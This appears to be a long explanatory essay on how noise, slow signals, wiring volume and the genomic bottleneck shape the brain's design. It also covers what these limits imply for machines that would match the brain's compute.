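The brain's most obvious defence against noise is averaging. Suppose N neurons all report the same quantity, each with an error of variance s². Let c be the noise correlation, the degree to which the errors of any two neurons rise and fall together. The variance of their sum has N terms of size s² and N(N − 1) terms of size cs². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the mean:

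s²(1/N + c(1 − 1/N)).

If c is 0, going from 100 to 10,000 neurons cuts the variance a hundredfold. If c is 0.1, the same increase cuts it by only about 8%, from 0.109s² to 0.1001s². No number of neurons can bring it below 0.1s², the variance that ten independent neurons would give.

If a neuron fires 10 spikes on average in some interval, with a variance equal to the mean, its count is typically off by 32%. Averaging 100 such neurons reduces the error to 3% if they are independent, but only to 10% if their noise correlation is 0.1.

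In 1994, Ehud Zohary, Michael Shadlen and William Newsome measured the correlation between pairs of neurons in an area of the monkey cortex that responds to motion. It averaged about 0.12, and they concluded that pooling more than about 100 neurons would gain the animal very little. Other areas give similar values. *How noise correlations impact the amount of information in superior colliculus* (Farbodkia, Shen and colleagues, 2014) found an average of 0.14 between neurons that respond to the same part of the visual field in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes.

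However, a brain can do better than a plain average. Suppose half the neurons prefer leftward motion and half prefer rightward, and the brain subtracts one group's activity from the other's. Noise that raises activity in both groups then cancels. Only noise that raises one group's activity and lowers the other's remains, because it affects the neurons exactly as a change in the motion would. The best possible estimate then has variance V + ε, where V is the variance without this noise and ε is now the variance the noise adds. Adding neurons reduces V but not ε.

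*Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* (2018) gives a good reason to expect such noise. Cortical neurons get their input from a smaller population of neurons, and they inherit its noise along with its signal. Adding more cortical neurons cannot remove an error already in the input.

Large recordings have started to test this. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* (2021) recorded hundreds of neurons at once in the visual cortex of awake mice watching moving stripes. Information about the direction of motion grew more slowly than the number of neurons, and extrapolation suggested that tens of thousands of neurons, far fewer than the area contains, would hold 95% of this information. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* (Smith and Parker, 2021) studied monkeys judging depth. Within an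 area, noise correlations were stronger between neurons with similar preferences, the pattern that harms coding, and fluctuations in these correlations were associated with changes in the animals' accuracy.

But slowing growth does not prove that the information has a tight cap. In 2021, Carsen Stringer and colleagues recorded up to 50,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex and could read out the angle of a pattern to within about 0.35 degrees. That is nearly 100 times finer than the differences mice have distinguished in behavioural tests. Any cap on this information is therefore well above what the animals use, and their mistakes probably arise later, perhaps because the rest of the brain interprets the signals imperfectly.

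A tight cap would also weaken the idea that the brain has so many neurons to compensate for noise. If 100 neurons already give nearly all the accuracy available, the next 10,000 would reduce the effect of noise almost no further. Those extra neurons either serve another purpose or are wasteful for a reason other than noise.

### Could reliable hardware drop the extra neurons?

Markus Meister, a neuroscientist Carlsmith consulted, suggested that the brain spreads one variable over many neurons because a single noisy neuron cannot represent it robustly. Silicon does not have this problem. In the spike-counting example above, a pool of 100 correlated neurons gives a value accurate to about 10%, which a computer can store in 3 or 4 bits.

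Recordings of many neurons at once seem to support him. In some experiments, thousands of neurons vary along only about ten dimensions, so their activity at any moment is close to a mixture of ten fixed patterns. A machine could perhaps compute directly with the ten numbers that give the amount of each pattern.

This may reflect the experiments more than the brain. Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli argued in 2015 that a simple task limits how many dimensions anyone can observe. If a monkey makes 8 kinds of reach, each lasting half a second, and neural activity takes a tenth of a second to change, the recording contains only about 40 distinct moments. The average activity in those moments cannot fill more than about 40 dimensions, even if the monkey has a billion neurons.

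Richer stimuli reveal more dimensions of neural activity. Tatsukawa and Teramae set out to explain why, in mice viewing natural images, the variance of the nth pattern of activity falls as 1/n. At that rate, the first ten of 1,000 patterns would account for only 39% of the total variance. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (2026) describes the noise as spread over many dimensions in a similar way, across brain regions and species, rather than limited to a few shared fluctuations.

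Neurons that look redundant may also represent other variables. An experimenter who shows only tilted lines will find thousands of neurons that respond to tilt, but the same neurons may also respond to colour, motion or the animal's own movements. If 1,000 neurons jointly represent 50 variables, there are 20 neurons per variable, and an experiment that varies only one will overstate the redundancy fiftyfold. Redundancy also has reasons besides noise. Engineers can often remove many of the connections from a trained artificial network with little loss in performance, even though its arithmetic is almost free of noise. Some of the brain's redundancy may likewise help it to learn, and a machine that learned in the same way might need it too.

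Another defence is that unreliable synapses are good design. In 2002, Levy and Baxter argued that a neuron with thousands of inputs receives far more information than its few output spikes can carry. It can therefore lose many of those inputs, and save the energy they would have used, with little loss of information. This is a convincing reason for evolution to have left synapses unreliable. But because the saving is in energy, a machine with more energy available could use fewer, more reliable connections.

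Noise could also be useful. James Malkin and colleagues (2024) trained artificial networks with a penalty for precise synapses, imitating the energy that precision requires. The networks kept their most important weights precise and let the others become noisy, so a synapse's noise came to reflect how much uncertainty there should be about its weight. If real synapses do this, their variability represents information that might be worth keeping in a noise-free machine. Such a machine could store the uncertainty as a second number beside each weight, which would perhaps double its memory and add some operations, but would still be a small addition compared with a hundred extra neurons.

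### How large the redundancy factor might be

The redundancy factor is the number of neurons the brain uses for each one a noise-free design would need. Estimates of this factor differ greatly depending on the argument used.

| Basis for the estimate | Implied factor |
|---|---|
| Neurons that seem redundant carry other variables | close to 1 |
| One reliable unit replaces a pool of the size at which averaging stops helping | about 100 |
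| Ten numbers replace thousands of neurons | several hundred |
| Von Neumann's bundles | about 20,000 wires and 60,000 components |

The last figure, 60,000, is hard to believe for whole neurons. Dividing 86 billion neurons by 60,000 gives about 1.4 million reliable units, fewer than the roughly 2 million axons that enter the brain from the eyes. The figure of several hundred depends on simple tasks, and the figure of 100 assumes that each pool represents only one variable. The evidence is compatible with a factor from 1 to a few hundred, and the lower half of that range seems more likely.

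Replacing redundant neurons with reliable units could cut the number of operations by a larger factor than the number of neurons. Suppose each reliable unit replaces ten neurons, each of which received the same message from ten noisy senders. The machine then has a tenth as many units, and each unit needs a tenth as many inputs, so the number of connections falls a hundredfold. If each neuron had instead received input from only one of the ten senders, the number of connections would fall only tenfold. Estimates of the compute that a machine would need depend a good deal on which case is closer to real wiring.

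No one has measured the factor for a whole brain. That would require knowing every variable that a population represents and how precisely the rest of the brain needs each one. Experiments so far have mostly tested one or two variables at a time in a single area.

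## How do slow signals and the volume of wiring limit the brain's design?

Extra neurons can make up for noise, but they cannot make a signal arrive sooner, and each one adds wiring. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest axons carry spikes at about 100 metres a second. Cannell points out in *Brain Efficiency* that both figures are about a million times lower than in computers, whose clocks run at around a billion cycles a second and whose signals move at roughly half the speed of light.

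### The hundred-step limit

A neuron usually needs more than a millisecond to do anything useful. It has to collect several incoming spikes, reach its threshold and pass a spike on, which takes roughly 5 to 10 milliseconds. In *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982), the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard compared this with how fast people act. Someone can recognise a picture and respond to it within about half a second, and

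500 ms ÷ 5 ms per step = 100 steps.

Whatever the brain does in that time has to fit into about a hundred steps in sequence. AI programs of the time needed millions.

The brain can meet this limit only by doing a very large number of things at once. If 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arrive at synapses every second, each 10-millisecond step includes 1e11 to 1e13 of them. Individual neurons contribute very little to each step. Even a neuron giving what Lennie called a strong signal, 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, fires only once every two steps, so the next neuron has no time to measure its average firing rate.

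One objection is that the limit depends on what counts as a step. A University of Hong Kong teaching page gives the example of printing a document, which is one step for the user who presses the button but many for the computer, which prints one letter after another. A single neural step could likewise involve many computations. Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network five to eight layers deep to reproduce one detailed simulated neuron, so a dozen neural steps might correspond to 60 to 96 layers. But that extra depth lies inside single cells, and a cell still can't use information from another part of the brain until a spike delivers it.

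### Serial and parallel methods

The time limit rules out some methods that need fewer operations overall. Suppose a machine has to compute the running total after each of 1,024 numbers. It can add the numbers one by one (a serial method), or it can use more additions but do many of them at once (a parallel method).

| Method | Additions | Steps in sequence | Time at 10 ms a step |
|---|---|---|---|
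| One by one | 1,023 | 1,023 | 10 seconds |
| Partly parallel | 2,036 | 19 | 0.19 seconds |
| Fewest steps | 9,217 | 10 | 0.1 seconds |

The one-by-one method needs the fewest additions but would take a neural circuit ten seconds. The method with the fewest steps needs nine times as many additions. The partly parallel method takes a few more steps than that, but needs only twice as many additions as the one-by-one method.

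Searching gives a similar result. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, a fast computer makes about 20 comparisons, each of which halves the remaining list. A machine with time for only one step would have to check all million names at once. With ten steps, it could make three comparisons per step, cutting the list to a quarter each time, and finish after 30 comparisons. A limit of a dozen steps is therefore far less wasteful than a limit of one or two, at least on problems that divide up this neatly.

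In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, argued that if some method recognised images with far fewer operations but needed 1,000 steps in sequence, evolution would not have found it, because brains are too slow to use it. Cannell replied that parallel methods do tend to use slightly more operations, but that simple operation counts leave out the energy needed to fetch data. A serial processor has to fetch data from distant memory, whereas a parallel machine with memory beside its processors avoids most of that transport.

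Byrnes compared the brain to a programmer who has to calculate a sine within two clock cycles and so must look up the answer in a giant table. With 200 cycles, a short program can calculate it using almost no memory. He added that a machine could combine a large parallel processor with a small, fast serial one. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022), he later likened this combination to giving a person a pocket calculator.

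Cannell's reply is mainly about energy and leaves open how many extra operations the brain's parallel methods use. The excess may be small for vision, because even artificial networks, which engineers can make as deep as they like, don't always benefit from more layers. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues found that a network with 1,202 layers made more errors on small images than one with 110. The brain's limit on sequential steps probably matters more for reasoning, where each result often determines what to work out next. In a minute of thought, a person has time for about 6,000 steps of 10 milliseconds each. A chip could do that many in 6 milliseconds, even if each step took 1,000 clock cycles.

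Slow signals may also explain why the cerebellum has so many neurons. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes suggests that the whole cerebellum is a workaround for signal delays. At 50 metres a second, a spike takes 20 milliseconds to travel the metre between foot and brain, and the reply takes another 20, so it helps to predict what the foot is about to do. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons but a much smaller share of its synapses. A machine with fast signals might therefore save most of the neurons by leaving it out, but a much smaller share of the operations. A robot would still need some prediction, because motors and sensors also have delays.

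### Faster axons take up more space

Evolution has two ways to speed up an axon. One is to make it thicker. In a bare axon, speed rises with the square root of width, so doubling the width makes spikes travel about 40% faster. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, doubling the width also doubles the energy the axon uses, and it quadruples the volume. The squid's giant axon is about half a millimetre wide and conducts at roughly 25 metres a second. By the square-root rule, a bare axon would have to be 8 millimetres wide to reach 100 metres a second.

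The other way is to wrap the axon in myelin, a fatty insulation. Speed then rises in proportion to width, and an insulated axon about 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide can carry signals as fast as the squid's with about a ten-thousandth of the cross-section. But very thin axons gain nothing from myelin, and myelin leaves little bare membrane for synapses. Most of the short axons in grey matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies and most synapses, have no myelin.

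An axon has to be thicker to carry spikes at a higher rate. In *Why a Bigger Brain?*, a 2015 book chapter, Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin report that an axon's width rises in proportion to its firing rate, so doubling the rate quadruples the volume. Each extra spike also carries less information than the one before. They therefore conclude that a brain should send only the information it needs to, at the lowest acceptable rate, over the shortest possible wires.

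The brain has very little spare room for thicker axons. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which contains about 4 kilometres of axon. If those axons average 0.3 micrometres across, they fill 28% of the cube. If they were twice as wide, they would need 1.13 cubic millimetres, more than the whole cube.

Thicker wires slow some signals down, because they push neurons apart and lengthen all the other connections. Dmitri Chklovskii, Thomas Schikorski and Charles Stevens worked out the best compromise in *Wiring Optimization in Cortical Circuits* (2002). Let V be the volume of a piece of grey matter and W the volume its wires fill.

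- Each wire's length L grows with the size of the tissue, as V^(1/3).
- For a fixed number of wires, W grows as L times width squared, so width grows as √(W/L).
- Speed grows as the square root of width, or (W/L)^(1/4).

Dividing length by speed gives

delay ∝ V^(5/12) / W^(1/4).

If the volume of everything other than wire stays fixed, delay is shortest when wire takes up three fifths of the total volume. The same fraction holds for dendrites, in which signals fade over a distance that also grows with the square root of width. In the team's electron microscope measurements, axons and dendrites filled close to three fifths of rodent grey matter.

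The predicted wire fraction is strikingly close to the measured one, but in the formula, delay depends surprisingly little on that fraction. If wires filled only 40% of the tissue, signals would take just 3% longer and the tissue would be a third smaller. An animal would presumably benefit from a brain that was that much smaller and needed fewer resources, so minimising delay cannot be the whole explanation for the measured fraction.

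Axons also have a minimum width. In a very thin axon, a single sodium channel that opens by accident can let in enough current to set off a spike. In a 2005 simulation, Aldo Faisal, John White and Laughlin found that axons narrower than about 0.1 micrometres fire so many accidental spikes that they are useless. Laughlin later told Scientific American that the problem begins at 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres, and that the brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six accidental spikes a second. Axons this noisy must be rare, because Lennie estimated that the cortex has enough energy for an average of only 0.16 spikes a second per neuron.

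Either way, many cortical axons are at most two or three times as wide as the narrowest that could work. This limit applies only to wires that use ion channels. The narrowest metal wires on modern chips are less than 20 nanometres wide, at most a fifth of Faisal's limit.

### Why larger brains are harder to connect

A brain cannot connect every neuron to every other. If each of 100 billion neurons sent a separate axon 0.1 micrometres wide to each of the others, the wiring would fill a ball nearly 9 kilometres across. A typical neuron connects to thousands of others, and as brains get larger, each neuron connects to a smaller fraction of the total.

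Even so, wiring takes up a larger share of bigger brains. Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski compared 59 mammal species in 2000 and found that the volume of white matter, which consists mostly of long insulated axons, rises as the 1.23 power of the volume of grey matter. A brain with ten times as much grey matter therefore has about 17 times as much white matter.

Signal delays also grow with brain size. Scientific American reports that signals take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. Axons are thicker in larger brains, but not by enough to offset the extra distance. If the corpus callosum, the bundle of axons that joins the two halves of the brain, grew enough with brain size to keep connections and delays constant, it would push the halves so far apart that the animal would gain nothing.

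The theoretical neurobiologist Mark Changizi argues that this explains why larger brains have more specialised areas. Neurons that work together are close to each other, and only a few long axons run between groups. The two halves of the human brain also do partly different jobs, which reduces the signalling between them. On this view, specialisation is a way of coping with size and is weak evidence of an animal's intelligence.

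Primates partly avoid this problem. In most mammals, neurons get larger as brains do, but Jon Kaas and colleagues found in 2007 that most cortical neurons are barely larger in primate species with bigger brains. When brain mass doubles from one primate species to another, the number of neurons roughly doubles, whereas in rodents it rises by only 60%. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. The human brain therefore uses volume efficiently by the standards of mammals, but that comparison doesn't show how compact a brain made of other materials could be.

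### Is the wiring as short as it could be?

The brain's wiring cost is the volume, energy and delay that its connections add. If selection has kept it low, connected neurons should sit close together. This is easiest to check in the worm *C. elegans*, because it has only 302 neurons and biologists have mapped nearly all of their connections.

In 1994 Christopher Cherniak treated the worm's nervous system as 11 clusters of neurons arranged along its body. He used a computer to calculate the total length of wire for all 39,916,800 possible orders of the clusters, and the real order needed the least. In 2006 Beth Chen, David Hall and Chklovskii calculated where each of 279 individual neurons should go to minimize wiring, with the sense organs and muscles held in place. Most of the calculated positions were close to the real ones, though some were far off.

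Marcus Kaiser and Claus Hilgetag reached a less favorable conclusion the same year, in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths*. They could cut the worm's total wiring by 48% by moving its neurons while keeping every connection. Rearranging 95 areas of the macaque cortex saved 32%. The two conclusions are compatible because a few long axons account for much of the total, so most neurons can be near their best positions while the total is still well above the minimum.

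Kaiser and Hilgetag also tested what the long axons are for. They built networks of the same size with only the shortest possible connections, and signals had to pass through significantly more neurons to cross them. Those extra steps matter when there is time for only a hundred or so. Studies of people also suggest that direct paths are useful. In 2009 Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues found that people with more direct paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs, and Edward Bullmore and colleagues found a similar link with working memory in 29 people. Bullmore concluded that "you can't simply minimize wiring".

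Saving wire is clearly one influence on the brain's design, but newer maps of whole circuits show that brains also use wire to keep paths short and connect useful partners. The FlyWire project's 2024 map of an adult fruit fly's brain contains 139,255 neurons. Counting only the stronger connections, each neuron sends signals to about 20 others, and a signal typically takes about four steps to get from one neuron to another. That is about as few as possible for a network of this size and density, since 20⁴ is 160,000. About 30% of the neurons belong to a densely connected core that helps to keep paths short. In the MICrONS map, neurons that respond to similar things connect to each other more often than their closeness alone would predict.

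However, a precise wiring pattern does not necessarily help a network learn. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, compared the wiring of the fly's visual system with random wiring in artificial networks trained to detect the direction of a moving edge. When both networks started from scratch, their errors did not differ. An earlier comparison had favored the fly's wiring, with an error of 0.514 against 0.698 after five training steps, but both networks had started from settings already trained on the fly's wiring.

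The fly's network still had slightly lower activity than the random one. That advantage also vanished when Dhiman compared it with a network in which each neuron kept its original number of inputs and outputs. But this second network kept at least two thirds of the fly's connections, which weakens the comparison. The experiment also covered only the first ten training steps and did not measure wire length. It does not support the idea that the fly's particular wiring makes learning faster, but the wiring could still save space or work better after training.

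Researchers have also penalised wiring in artificial networks. In 2023 Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues placed 100 artificial neurons in a simulated box and penalised long connections during training. The networks still learned their task, and they developed several features of real brains, including tightly connected groups with short paths between them. Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson had earlier evolved small networks in computer simulations. When they selected for fewer connections as well as performance, the networks divided into modules and adapted more quickly to new tasks. Selection for less wiring might therefore have improved the brain in other ways, although these networks were tiny.

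Limiting the number of connections can reduce accuracy. Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Constrained Hebbian learning supports efficient representational allocation under structural constraints*, trained sparse networks on combined sound and video. A Hebbian rule produced more compact internal codes than backpropagation, the standard training method for artificial networks, but slightly lower accuracy on some datasets.

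### A slow clock and a large memory

Cannell argues that a slow clock is the right choice for a machine with only 10 watts, the figure he uses for the brain. Electronic switches running at the brain's low voltages could still be a thousand times faster than neurons, so he thinks the brain is slow because every operation uses energy. A brain-like machine running a thousand times faster would draw 10 kilowatts, and one running a million times faster would draw 10 megawatts.

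A 10-watt machine can therefore take faster steps only by doing less in each one. If every step uses the whole memory, then for a given amount of power

memory × steps per second = constant.

Cannell estimates that the brain can store up to 1e15 bits, in 2e14 synapses of about 5 bits each. A machine with the same power and a clock a million times faster could use only 1e9 bits, or 125 megabytes. An animal that learns has to store its experience, and Cannell estimates that a lifetime of experience also comes to about 1e15 bits. He concludes that a large memory is worth more than a fast clock.

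Byrnes thinks people store far less than this. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he first estimated 10 gigabytes at most. He raised this to 100 gigabytes, or about 1e12 bits, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He suggests the brain has many more synapses than bits because each synapse both stores information and calculates with it. A fact that the brain uses in 1,000 different calculations may need 1,000 synapses.

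The visual cortex shows how this could happen. It has to detect edges everywhere in the visual field, and each small patch of cortex probably has to learn to do so separately. A computer can store one edge detector and apply it to each part of the image in turn. This saves memory and wiring but not operations, because the detector still has to run on every part of the image. In a related objection to Byrnes's estimate, Cannell argued that compressing the brain's memory would increase the compute needed to use it.

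Another reply to Cannell accepts his reasoning about what is possible on 10 watts but denies that machines must keep to that limit. One reader of *Brain Efficiency* compared brains with birds, which fly a long way per calorie. A plane gets from New York to London faster, and jet fuel is easy to buy, as is electricity. Cannell estimated that a human-level AI using 1 kilowatt would need about $2,000 of power and cooling a year, and he agreed that energy probably wouldn't tightly limit the first such systems. Cooling is also much easier for machines. By his figures, the brain gives off about 0.1 watts per square centimetre of its surface, while a modern processor can give off around 100.

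But extra power does not necessarily make thought faster. Cannell calculated that one graphics chip from 2021 could perform enough operations per second to match a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed, so holding one brain-sized network would take about 1,000 chips. Because fetching a weight from memory takes much longer than calculating with it, the chips would work best by using each weight for many copies of the network at once. They would run about 1,000 copies at human speed rather than one copy 1,000 times faster.

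That calculation assumes that each step uses every weight, but some language models already use only a fraction of their weights at each step. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each fragment of a word. A machine that reads an eighteenth of its memory at each step can take up to 18 times as many steps for the same memory traffic.

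## How much of a brain can a genome specify?

Every connection in a brain has to form as the animal grows from a single fertilised cell. Most of the instructions come from the genome, the animal's complete DNA. DNA has four chemical letters, so each letter can carry 2 bits. The human genome has 3 billion letters and therefore holds at most 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes.

A list of the brain's connections would be far longer than the genome. Identifying one neuron among 1e11 takes log₂(1e11), or about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 1e14 synapses takes 3.7e15 bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and it doesn't include the strength of each synapse. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador based an influential argument on this calculation in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). *On the Existence of Information Bottlenecks in Living and Non-Living Systems* (2023) puts the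 list at 4.6 petabytes, about ten times Zador's figure, partly because it allows 7,000 synapses per neuron.

A more compact list of connections would help only a little. If each neuron's 1,000 targets are all among the nearest million neurons and can be listed in any order, about 11 bits per synapse are enough, but the list is still nearly 200,000 times too long for the genome. The genome also has to specify the rest of the body, and much of its sequence probably does nothing useful. Comparisons between mammals suggest that selection preserves only about a tenth of the genome, or 75 megabytes.

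Animals with small brains have no such shortage.

| Animal | Neurons | Genome, in bits | Wiring list, in bits | List ÷ genome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | 2e8 | 6e4 | 0.0003 |
| Fruit fly | 1.4e5 | 3.6e8 | 5e7 | 0.13 |
| Mouse | 1e8 | 5e9 | 3e12 | 500 |
| Human | 1e11 | 6e9 | 3.7e15 | 600,000 |

The fly's list covers only the stronger connections in the FlyWire map, and the mouse's assumes 1,000 synapses per neuron. A worm's genome could hold its whole wiring diagram thousands of times over, but it may still encode rules instead of a list. Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023) note in *Complex computation from developmental priors* that an earlier model based on interactions between genes yielded rules for the worm's electrical connections.

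### How a short code builds a large network

A rule can be much shorter than the network it builds. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire up a grid of any size. Rules about cell types are more useful. A 2023 survey of gene activity found about 3,300 cell types in the human brain. If the genome used one byte for each pair of types to store the chance that two such cells connect, the full table would take up 11 megabytes, however many neurons the brain had. But the table would treat all cells of a type alike.

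Chemical gradients can distinguish cells of the same type by position. Some cells release a molecule that becomes more dilute with distance, and other cells can sense from its concentration how far they are from the source. Roger Sperry proposed in 1963 that chemical labels guide axons from the eye to their targets in the brain. Biologists later found that many of these labels vary gradually across both the eye's tissue and the target tissue, so a few gradients can lay out a whole map of the visual field. *MorphoNAS* (2025) evolved a simulated genome that used three diffusing chemicals to grow a network with exactly the 31 neurons and 87 connections set as its target. The target included only totals of this kind, not which neurons should connect.

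Axons also recognise their partners by touch, through proteins on the surfaces of cells. In *Rewiring an olfactory circuit by altering the combinatorial code of cell-surface proteins*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) changed the combination of these proteins, including some that attract partners and others that repel them, on one type of smell neuron in the fruit fly. This type detects a male pheromone and normally discourages males from courting each other. Changing a handful of proteins, with no instructions for individual synapses, switched nearly all of its connections to a different type of neuron, which promotes courtship. The new partner's response to odours changed, and males courted other males much more.

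Activity then refines the rough wiring. Before a young mammal's eyes open, waves of spontaneous spikes cross the retina, so neighbouring cells tend to fire together. Hebbian learning can use this to sharpen the map of the visual field. In 1973 Christoph von der Malsburg showed that a simple Hebbian rule makes a simulated visual cortex organise itself into groups of neurons that respond most strongly to edges at particular angles. The growing brain also makes more synapses than it keeps and prunes the surplus, so the initial wiring doesn't have to be exact.

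*Could a computer scientist build a brain?*, by Kerstjens and Zador, treats development as a programming problem. A single cell has to build a brain within about a year by running a program of about a gigabyte. The program is too small to store every synapse, and axons would take too long to find their targets by blind search. Kerstjens and Zador find that these limits on size and time lead a programmer to much the same strategies that embryos use.

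Nobody has yet found a set of rules that reproduces a whole mammalian brain. *Coming up short* reports that models using simple wiring rules to build human brain networks do not accurately capture the long-range connections. Some of the genome's capacity may go to guiding these connections.

### Zador's argument

Zador calls the mismatch between genome and wiring the genomic bottleneck. He starts from how much animals can do with little or no experience. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch. Closely related species of deer mice dig different burrows, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs the type of burrow its own species digs. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from wiring present at or soon after birth, and much less from clever learning.

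Selection has an obvious reason to favour this. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a study that Zador co-wrote, describe it with a simple model. If c is an animal's rate of correct performance and α sets how dangerous mistakes are, its chance p of being alive changes each day as

p(t + 1) = p(t)[1 − α(1 − c(t))].

With α = 0.1, an animal that performs at 98% from birth has a 94% chance of surviving its first 30 days. One that starts at 50% and improves steadily to 98% has a 45% chance.

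There is strong evolutionary pressure to inherit skills, but the genome is too small to store them connection by connection. Zador argues that it must instead encode general wiring rules, and that such rules are more likely to work in new situations. He points to the visual and auditory parts of the cortex, which have quite similar wiring although they do different jobs.

He adds that evolution could have made the human genome larger. The marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times as large, which suggests to him that the limit might be "a feature rather than a bug". This is the weakest step in his argument. A genome 40 times larger would still be about 15,000 times too small to hold the wiring list. Most of the lungfish's extra DNA is sequences that copied themselves around the genome, and mutation limits how many useful letters selection can keep free of errors, so genome size is a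 poor guide to how much inherited design a species could have had.

### Networks that generate other networks

Shuvaev and colleagues tested the idea with pairs of artificial networks. The large network in each pair performs a task, and the small one stands in for the genome. Every neuron in the large network has a label made of binary digits. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them, so running it on every pair fills in the whole large network. The researchers trained the two in alternation:

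1. Train the large network briefly on its task.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the resulting weights.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the small network's approximations, and repeat.

They did this 500 times for the image tasks, then measured how well the large network performed with the generated weights alone. This performance corresponds to an animal's ability at birth.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Before training | Fully trained, uncompressed |
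|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Same | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Recognising small photographs | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | 3.3 million | about 3,500-fold | close to trained score | – |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | close to trained score | – |

Random guessing would score 10% on either image task. When the team shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, accuracy fell to 10%, so the small network had captured more than the overall distribution of the weights.

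The compression ratios are less impressive than they look, because the large networks were far bigger than some of the tasks required. Barabási and colleagues report that an ordinary single-layer network with 7,840 weights reaches 93% accuracy on the same handwritten digits. Shuvaev and colleagues needed 1,973 numbers to reach 94%, about a quarter as many, so most of their 322-fold compression came from starting with an oversized network.

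Barabási and colleagues used a method closer to biology. Each artificial neuron expresses a set of genes to different degrees, and a second table gives the strength of the interaction between each pair of genes. If X holds the gene expression of the neurons and O the interactions, the weights are

W = XOXᵀ.

Training changes X and O, but doesn't change W directly. At first this reduced the number of parameters only slightly, because X needs an entry for every gene in every neuron. Matching the ordinary network's 93% took nine genes and 90% as many parameters as the original network had weights.

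The researchers then placed the neurons on a grid and let each gene's expression fade with distance from a centre, as in a chemical gradient. Each gene then needs only three numbers per layer, two for the position of its centre and one for its width, however many neurons the layer has. The single-layer network reached over 80% with less than 2% of the original number of parameters, and a two-layer network did so with about 0.025%, a 4,000-fold compression. Both used roughly 150 numbers. The two-layer network was compressed so much more mainly because it originally had 80 times as many parameters.

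Gradients can describe wiring with few parameters, but the experiment does not show that biological rules have an advantage over other compact schemes. For the two-layer network, a scheme that combined random patterns was about as accurate with the same number of parameters.

Later work extended the method to networks with memory and networks that grow. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, trained networks to report whether the last n digits in a stream contained an odd number of ones, and added a copy of the same module each time n increased. With 40 levels of difficulty and 80 neurons per module, setting the connections between modules directly would take about 250,000 weights, but a generator with a few thousand parameters was enough. With modules of fewer than 60 neurons, the generated networks also withstood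 random changes to their weights better than directly trained ones.

A genome has to produce a brain that works at every age, because young animals must behave while their brains are still growing. Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026), in *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, evolved a small generator that takes age as one of its inputs and wires up a growing network. The simulated animals had to follow moving stripes or approach a light. Generators evolved for a single age mostly failed at other ages, but those evolved for three ages often worked at the ages in between. The generator did not have to determine when each neuron appears or where it sits, as a genome must, because the researchers fixed both in advance.

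*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) goes further by using a simulated genome to grow the network. Networks grown this way were 8.4 times as likely to be competent as randomly wired ones, though the comparison is rough because the random networks also had a different spread of weights. Letting synapses change during a network's lifetime also helped, but the wiring it grew with mattered most.

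### A crude design or a good filter

The bottleneck could give engineers a large advantage. DeepSeek-V3.1's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, about 900 times the capacity of the human genome. A copy of the model starts with everything the original learned, whereas a child inherits wiring rules and has to learn the rest. A designer with that much storage could also tailor each part of a network to its job instead of repeating a few patterns, as the genome has to.

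Zador sees the bottleneck as a regulariser, something that discourages a learner from fitting accidents in its training examples. He illustrates the problem with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The natural next number is 10, but a curve with five adjustable parameters can pass through all four points and then predict 42 or any other number. Allowing only straight lines gives 10. Similarly, a small genome may have room only for patterns that recur over many generations. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) takes the same view and describes a newer version of the method, in which the small network generates a range of possible weights for each connection instead of one exact value.

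The best evidence that compression can help comes from a simulated cheetah. Without compression, the cheetah often learned odd ways of moving, such as sliding on its back. Networks generated from a compressed genome ran normally from the start, and they adapted much faster than uncompressed networks when Shuvaev and colleagues raised gravity by 50%. However, these networks were compressed only 4.9-fold, far less than a human genome would need.

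The image tasks gave mixed results. A network generated for handwritten digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. Transfer from photographs to house numbers worked better, with generated weights cutting training from about 20 passes through the images to one. Copying all the original weights gave the same improvement but required 92 times as many parameters. When only the first layer was transferred, the generated version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. Compression seems to help with features that many images share, such as edges, but not with those specific to one set of images.

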